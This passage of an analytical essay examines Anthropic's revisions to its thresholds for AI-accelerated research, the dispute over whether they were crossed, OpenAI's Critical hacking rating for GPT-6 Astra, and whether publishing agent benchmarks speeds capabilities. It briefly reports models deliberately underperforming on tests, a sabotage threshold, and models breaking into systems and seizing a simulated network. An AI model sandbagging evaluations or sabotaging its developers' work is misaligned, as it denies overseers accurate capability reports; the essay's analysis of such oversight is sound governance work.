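In the same month, Anthropic removed some fixed rules that would have made weak testing easier to spot. The old policy specified spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. It also required a safety margin for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The new policy required testers to match the effort they expected from real attackers. Anthropic argued that the science of testing was too immature to support an exact margin. That is a fair reason to drop the number, but an outsider can more easily check whether a company spent 1% than whether it tried as hard as an attacker would.

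Anthropic also relied partly on staff judgement when its tests of AI research were close to saturation. In February 2026, it used a staff survey to help conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A critic quoted by the forum user wunan pointed out that heavy users of one Claude model had reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. The critic thought Anthropic had provided little evidence against an imminent acceleration, while wunan suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains.

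A survey can therefore err in either direction. A company can use one to get a low reading if it decides afterwards which answers would count as crossing the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February risk report also relied on unpublished tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Unlike the public, METR could ask the company more than two dozen questions.

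A company can also make a high score less burdensome by changing what its policy requires in response, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that the old policy required certain safeguards at certain capability levels and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

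Timing can temporarily keep a model out of an assessment. Since July 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have described its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report used 15 July, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a long time ago at the current pace. Another rule limits this gap by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself decides that the model poses such risks. The policy therefore allows a delay, but nobody has documented Anthropic using it to hide a high score.

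The model may also underperform on purpose, as models have done in experiments. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after considering an AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the testing.

### Four wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research, the ability that matters most for the research route.

| Version | What would count as crossing the threshold |
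|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: AI fully automates entry-level AI research. Upper level: AI dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but "progress" means the overall capabilities of AI, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and further acceleration seems likely |

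On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found the lower level of version 2.1 hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it removed that level in version 3.0. The level had required a written case that Anthropic's models would not sabotage its work. Anthropic did not simply drop this precaution, though the timing looks convenient. It had already begun to write sabotage reports without waiting for a model to reach that level. The current policy also has a separate threshold for sabotage, which a model can meet with only moderate independence and a moderate ability to deceive.

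Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had made the opposite criticism of an earlier version. He argued that a system able to do an entry-level researcher's work might already speed up AI research considerably, because it would be fast, cheap and superhuman at some tasks. Yet the policy required only its weaker security standard until a model was close to causing dramatic acceleration. By that argument, version 3.0 removed the more useful of the two levels. Anthropic acknowledges in the current policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

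The change in version 3.1 matters because doubling researchers' productivity usually speeds up progress by less than a factor of two. The median twofold productivity gain in the staff survey would therefore not meet the threshold.

The July version also settled whether AI that only offsets a slowdown can cross the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, because easy ideas were running out, and AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold. It wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a constant pace is weak evidence of one. The drawback is that a company could become completely dependent on AI for its research, which has implications for oversight, without triggering this part of the threshold.

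### How much acceleration is a doubling?

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Now suppose AI speeds up the improvement of methods but the company gets new chips at the same rate as before. Computing power still supplies a factor of 3, so better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of progress in methods at the old rate, so research on methods would have to run three times as fast as before to reach the threshold.

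Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that same threefold acceleration as the level of danger. He estimated that reaching it would probably require AI that can do more than 75% of AI research tasks, and that progress might become much faster soon afterwards. He therefore wanted companies to pause earlier, when the pace of software progress had doubled and AI was plausibly the cause. Companies could continue only if they already had very strong protections, including security against state hackers and outside approval of major decisions.

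In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress in methods gives a factor of 9, and computing power again gives 3. The total is 27, which is a year and a half of progress at the old pace, made in one year. Davidson's warning sign therefore corresponds to an overall acceleration of 1.5, and his danger level to Anthropic's threshold of 2. The match is approximate, because he compares progress with the years 2020 to 2023 and because computing power and methods may not contribute equally. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's threshold is too high to serve as an early warning.

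### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed it

Estimates of the acceleration approached the threshold in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's public risk report in August put it at less than a factor of 2. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at at least 1.5, as reported by thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 in October put it at about 1.7. In November, METR estimated that the pace was about twice the old one and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

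These statements differ in wording but don't contradict one another, since an acceleration of 1.9 would fit them all. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR analysed Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97, which is indeed less than 2. If the old pace was ten points a year on a capability index, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 0.3 points over a year, far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Readers of the August report could not have known how close the company was to 2.

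After METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, said that the threshold of dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. The policy's text partly supports her reading. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration easily meets the second condition.

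According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that part of the rise in Anthropic's scores came from the unusually large training run behind Mythos. Such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for it leaves an acceleration of only 1.4, which would put the company well short of the threshold. The objection would also undermine the forecast, because a one-off jump gives no reason to expect the pace to continue.

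Buck Shlegeris answers that METR's conclusion rests mainly on parts of its analysis that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores are the only part left unredacted. He is right that Ord's point doesn't affect most of METR's evidence, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence is strong enough to answer Ord. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did test METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. His test is a useful check, though public data cover only released models.

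Anthropic did not say at first whether it agreed with Cotra. In the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected of its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications.

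The admission came in a filing to investors, where a company that leaves out a known risk can face lawsuits. Understating the risk in a voluntary safety report carries no such penalty. Anthropic may also have had better evidence by then, since it had trained stronger models after the August report.

If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from its public risk report, the company must give at least one outside reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer can then publish an assessment that leaves out confidential details. In that case, Anthropic also plans to do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. A delay is less likely, because Anthropic would have to be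 clearly ahead of all its competitors or have strong evidence that they were all managing the risk well. Neither is easy to establish while OpenAI is trying to build its own automated researcher.

### OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI was quicker to report a result that disrupted its own work. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in hacking for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in hacking.

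Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The designation cost OpenAI sales, because some customers would have paid for those abilities.

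This case is still only moderate evidence that companies will report unwelcome results. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so a low score a few weeks later would have been hard to believe. The designation also had commercial value, because OpenAI was advertising Astra as the best model for cybersecurity and could sell defenders a restricted form of the same ability. The harm to OpenAI was also limited, since it began releasing Astra two days after the announcement.

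Outsiders can also check claims about hacking much more easily than claims about the pace of a company's research. AISI later ran Astra on its own simulated network, Zero Energy, and the model took control in every completed run. If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, AISI could have exposed the error without the company's internal data. But the decisive evidence for Anthropic's research threshold is inside the company, which decides how much of it to publish.

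### The case for changing thresholds

Companies wrote their first thresholds before models had the relevant abilities, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. If companies could never revise their policies, they would have to keep safeguards against dangers that turned out to be small, and the policies would not cover dangers that nobody had foreseen. Anthropic also argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

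Anthropic's record partly supports this defence, because not all the revisions have made the policy easier to satisfy. The 2024 version that downgraded self-replication also introduced the threshold for AI research. The 2025 version added a threshold for weapons development by state programmes, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic acknowledges that dramatic acceleration has been difficult to define, and the four wordings support this.

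Its argument for weakening the commitment to pause is about competition. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Davidson accepts a version of this argument and would let a company exceed its own speed limit if obeying it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The weakness is that every company can make this argument about the others, and each judges for itself how cautious its competitors are.

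thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange on this subject between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of reasons to doubt the company's intentions. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These are evidence that Anthropic will accept costs for safety or security, but it chose each of them itself. A threshold is supposed to work even when the company would prefer not to pay.

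Companies may at least be more candid when crossing a threshold has milder consequences. Anthropic could acknowledge crossing its research threshold partly because this did not require it to stop. A policy that forced an immediate pause would protect people better if the company applied it honestly, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to find that its models were just below the threshold.

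A company could keep the benefits of revising its thresholds by separating revisions from the verdict on any particular model. Whenever it changes a threshold, it could publish the result under both the old and new wording and let an outside reviewer decide whether the change was justified. For Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors, that would mean continuing to report whether they can do the work of an entry-level researcher, even though the policy no longer requires this.

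## The 2023 funding call for agent benchmarks: whether publishing a test speeds up the capability

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to fund harder tests of AI agents. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly every task within five to twenty years, others expected them to run into fundamental limits soon, and the benchmarks of the time couldn't show which group was right. But developers can also use a test of how far agents are from doing dangerous work to see what to improve, so publishing one might make agents capable of that work sooner.

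### The call and the survey

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would show whether and when agents could replace people in large professions, cause destruction on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hugely accelerate research, especially AI research. Its grants ran from $300,000 to $3 million. It gave priority to tests with construct validity, scores that rise gradually as models improve, and at least some tasks with serious consequences. Its example of such a task was AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. Applicants couldn't use the money mainly to design better agents, but every project had to run at least one agent on its tasks. The call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants, and a new one followed in February 2025.

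Before the launch, Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, asked 47 people whether it would do more harm than good. All had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years. Cotra wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people takes a risky step that most of the others consider harmful. She told the respondents she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits were larger, because good tests could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would allow precautions tied to what models can do. The survey also covered a companion call for broader studies of language models' effects.

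Of the 30 people who answered, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The choice of recipients is a bigger problem. Cotra picked them herself, though she tried to cover different schools of thought. A critic pointed out that she had much influence over the field's funding, that her request began by saying she wanted to launch the call, and that the survey wasn't anonymous. Anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to support it. One respondent, Paul Christiano, was her husband. She disclosed this and barred his organisation's evaluation team, which later became METR, from applying.

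Nobody had measured how much a benchmark speeds up the ability it tests, so even a better sample would have produced only opinions. The written comments better show what the answer depends on. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, would have objected to a $5 million training run on a large variety of games, but not to smaller runs costing under about $1 million. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call would help. He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed a dangerous ability.

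### How a test could speed up progress

AI researchers improve their methods largely by trial and error, and a benchmark gives them the score they need to tell which variation worked. Cotra acknowledged that a good result may also reveal a commercial use and attract investment.

Developers can also train on the tasks, or on others like them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a reinforcement learning platform. So a grant for automatically scored agent tasks may also pay for a training environment.

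It is less certain whether this produces a more capable model. In a forum discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, one participant raised two possibilities: training on a set of quantum physics questions could make a model smarter in general, or just teach it trivia. Researchers might use the score only to choose between algorithms, which could speed up progress even if no model ever trained on the questions. But if models memorise the questions, the score becomes useless for that purpose too.

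The usual reply is that AI companies already have plenty of private tests, so a public one informs everyone else without helping the companies much. This is convincing for the largest developers, which can hire experts to write thousands of tasks, but less so for smaller ones, which may depend on public tests. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath supports both sides, because it shows that a developer can get a hard test without a charity's help and that a good test is worth paying for.

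Defenders of benchmarks also reply that governments need public evidence. A rule that applies only above some level of ability requires a way to measure that level. They add that many policymakers would regulate AI more strictly if they believed it would matter a great deal, and that a result named in advance could persuade them. One participant in a forum discussion suggested asking politicians which result would change their minds, but another doubted that politicians could predict this.

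The public evidence does have large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the abilities that matter under EU rules and found no questions on AI research, self-replication or evading human oversight. RE-Bench and RepliBench were already out, so this finding applies only to the benchmarks the study examined.

The benefit may not last, because harder tests saturate too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 even newer agent benchmarks were ceasing to show an upper limit on what AI systems could do. A new test may therefore be useful for only a year or two as evidence that AI systems lack a capability, but any progress it caused would remain.

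A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether anyone acts on the results. Suppose that publishing a test brings a dangerous ability forward by one month and also gives six months' more warning. If there is a 10% chance that governments or companies use the warning, the expected gain is 0.6 months of preparation, less than the month lost. The break-even point is about 17%. Someone who agrees with Soares that there is no workable plan will put the chance lower than that, and someone who expects test results to trigger regulation will put it higher. (A month of warning and a month of lost time needn't be equally valuable, of course.)

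### Tests that developers want to pass, and tests they don't

Publishing a test is easier to justify for some abilities than for others. Another forum discussion began when someone asked why people consider capability benchmarks to be safety work. The questioner understood the purpose of tests of bioweapons capabilities, because companies use them to make their products less dangerous. But the questioner was puzzled by tests of programming and AI research, which seem most valuable to someone building an AI system to do AI research.

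Participants in the discussion of Humanity's Last Exam made a similar distinction. One thought developers were unlikely to try to raise a model's score on bioterrorism or cybercrime, but called automated research "much dicier". Another worried that a dishonest developer might train for harmful abilities anyway, and expected companies that were more honest to train on general biology and chemistry questions, which help with misuse but aren't specific to it.

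Hacking may no longer belong in the safe group, since developers sell that skill to network defenders. Self-replication fits better because few customers want it.

AI research is the hardest case because it bears most directly on takeover and developers openly pursue it. Public evidence about this ability is therefore valuable, but a good test of it is also useful to the companies. A company trying to automate its own research has good reason to build such tests itself, so a public one may add little acceleration. One defender of benchmarks argued that a lack of tests isn't holding developers back and that more of them would hardly change the pace. This seems plausible for the leading companies, though nobody in the discussion offered a measurement.

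### An experiment with matched training data

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study based on work at Apple, provides some evidence on what happens when developers aim at a benchmark. The researchers chose web text for training by how closely it resembled benchmark questions. They had a program convert each of ten million sampled documents, and each example question, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. They ranked documents highest if they were close to any one of the questions. They then trained a second program on this ranking to sort the whole collection, and normally kept the top 10%.

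They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with existing ones. Models trained on text matched to ten standard benchmarks reached the same average score on them as models trained on text from the best existing filters, using 35 to 55% of the computing power.

The table shows three larger models, each with seven billion parameters, trained on equal amounts of text from the same collection.

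| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With an existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained to target the ten standard benchmarks scored highest on those and lowest on the others. Targeting a single benchmark had a more extreme effect. In a smaller experiment, training on text matched to PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, gave the best PIQA score (82.6) but only 27.0 on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores about 25. Training on text matched to MMLU gave an MMLU score of 53.0.

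The models became better at these kinds of question without having seen the answers, so contamination doesn't explain the gains. The researchers matched text to the benchmarks' practice questions, and matching it to the real test questions instead raised the average score only from 62.3 to 62.4.

The model aimed at the ten standard benchmarks may have lost less general ability than the two-point gap on the other benchmarks suggests, because both competing models may have had an advantage there. One was trained on text matched to those benchmarks. The other used the existing filter, whose designers chose it partly by benchmark results, and the 39 benchmarks come from their test suite.

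Aiming at benchmarks doesn't always produce a narrow model, either. The model aimed at 39 of the benchmarks scored 65.0 on the other ten, slightly above a model trained with the existing filter and 1.7 points above one trained on unfiltered text. Scores on untargeted benchmarks didn't improve when the researchers went from one target to five, but rose steadily as they added more.

Developers can raise their score on a narrow benchmark without improving much else, and the result misleads everyone who relies on it. With a broad and realistic set of tasks, the easiest way to raise the score may be to build a more capable agent. Funders therefore face a tradeoff. Open Philanthropy put construct validity first, which makes a score more informative but also makes the test a better guide for developers.

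The experiment doesn't show that publishing benchmarks speeds up AI progress. It used small models and mostly short questions, not agents doing long tasks, and it compared ways of choosing text at one point in time. If training methods normally improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of its research threshold, the study's average saving of 2.1 times over the existing filter would equal about eight months of progress, but only once and only on the targeted tests. The existing filter was itself a product of benchmark testing, so we can't infer from the study how fast the field would have moved without public benchmarks.

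### Keeping tasks private or changing them

Test designers have several ways to limit the damage when developers try to raise their scores on a test. Most were meant to keep scores accurate, and they don't necessarily slow the growth of the ability being tested. Each also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Private tasks prevent direct training on the answers. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found no robust link between private test sets and slower saturation, while a benchmark's age was the strongest predictor. Secrecy can still be useful, since real progress saturates private tests too, but the finding suggests that it won't keep a test hard for long. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. Anyone could inspect the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas the public had to wait for Epoch AI to find and disclose the faults in FrontierMath's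 hidden problems.

Hidden questions may also reward the wrong skills. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and customers. Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten of them and widened it on three. In the simulation, a private test covers a slightly different mix of skills from its public counterpart. For example, the private version of a clinical test put more weight on general reasoning, which the simulated developers had already built up, and less on medical knowledge.

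The researchers chose those mixes themselves, so the count of ten to three can't be used to predict what happens with real benchmarks. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say that no natural experiment exists to test them. They also left out companies' internal capability tests, which matter most for takeover risk.

Delayed release means publishing the tasks only after they have served their purpose, so outsiders can check everything, but late. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year, so a check made a year later would cover much weaker models than those in use. Holding back scores instead of tasks may achieve little. When Dave and colleagues kept the mix of skills the same and changed only how scores were reported, including by delaying them, the gaps widened about as often as they narrowed.

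*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends replacing the tasks regularly, which deals with ageing directly. But this is expensive. As models improve, writing a task they can't do takes scarcer experts, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). Each change also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a score moved because of the model or the new tasks. Keeping some old tasks in every edition would help, but developers have had the longest to prepare for those.

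### Showing only part of the test

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a compromise in which the evaluator reveals a few randomly drawn tasks in each round. Developers who know the full list in advance do best by training only for that list. If they know only that the evaluator will draw tasks at random from a hidden collection, they do best by preparing for everything they think it might contain, which can include abilities the evaluator has no test for.

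Showing fewer tasks makes the score noisier. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of σ and the evaluator draws k of them from a large collection, the average has a standard error of about σ/√k. Showing more tasks teaches developers what the evaluator tends to test. In the model, after t rounds, the limit on how far developers' aims can drift from what society needs is proportional to

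kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter to society. With N = 400, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tasks shown per round (k) | Standard error of the score | Limit on drift after 10 rounds, as a share of its maximum | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 2% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 9% | 33% |
| 32 | 0.18σ | 44% | 80% |

An evaluator who keeps finding and filling gaps in the collection can stop the drift from growing, which makes it possible to reveal more tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely change them, which they say is normal for many benchmarks. Updating faster is hard. HELM, a large benchmark collection at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

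Partial disclosure lets outsiders check the revealed tasks, but they must trust the evaluator about the rest and about whether the draw was random. With only a few tasks per round, they also can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to luck. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce auditability and public accountability.

The model also treats broad ability as the goal. That suits a test of usefulness, but the worry about the 2023 call was that developers would improve dangerous capabilities too quickly. A test that makes developers prepare for every task they can imagine gives more accurate scores, but it may also speed up those capabilities. The model doesn't cover developers who want a low score, as they may on a weapons test.

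*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a companion paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence for that. The SAT, the American university entrance exam, works roughly this way. So do the face-recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, which keeps its images secret and publishes detailed reports. Outsiders can then judge whether the test makes sense, but they can't reproduce a score, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, whereas Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards for language models, also sells training data to developers.

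An AI test needs tighter secrecy than an exam for people because a model's developer can record every question that reaches its servers. Even if the questions stayed secret, the published description of a test of AI research ability may be enough to show developers what to work on.
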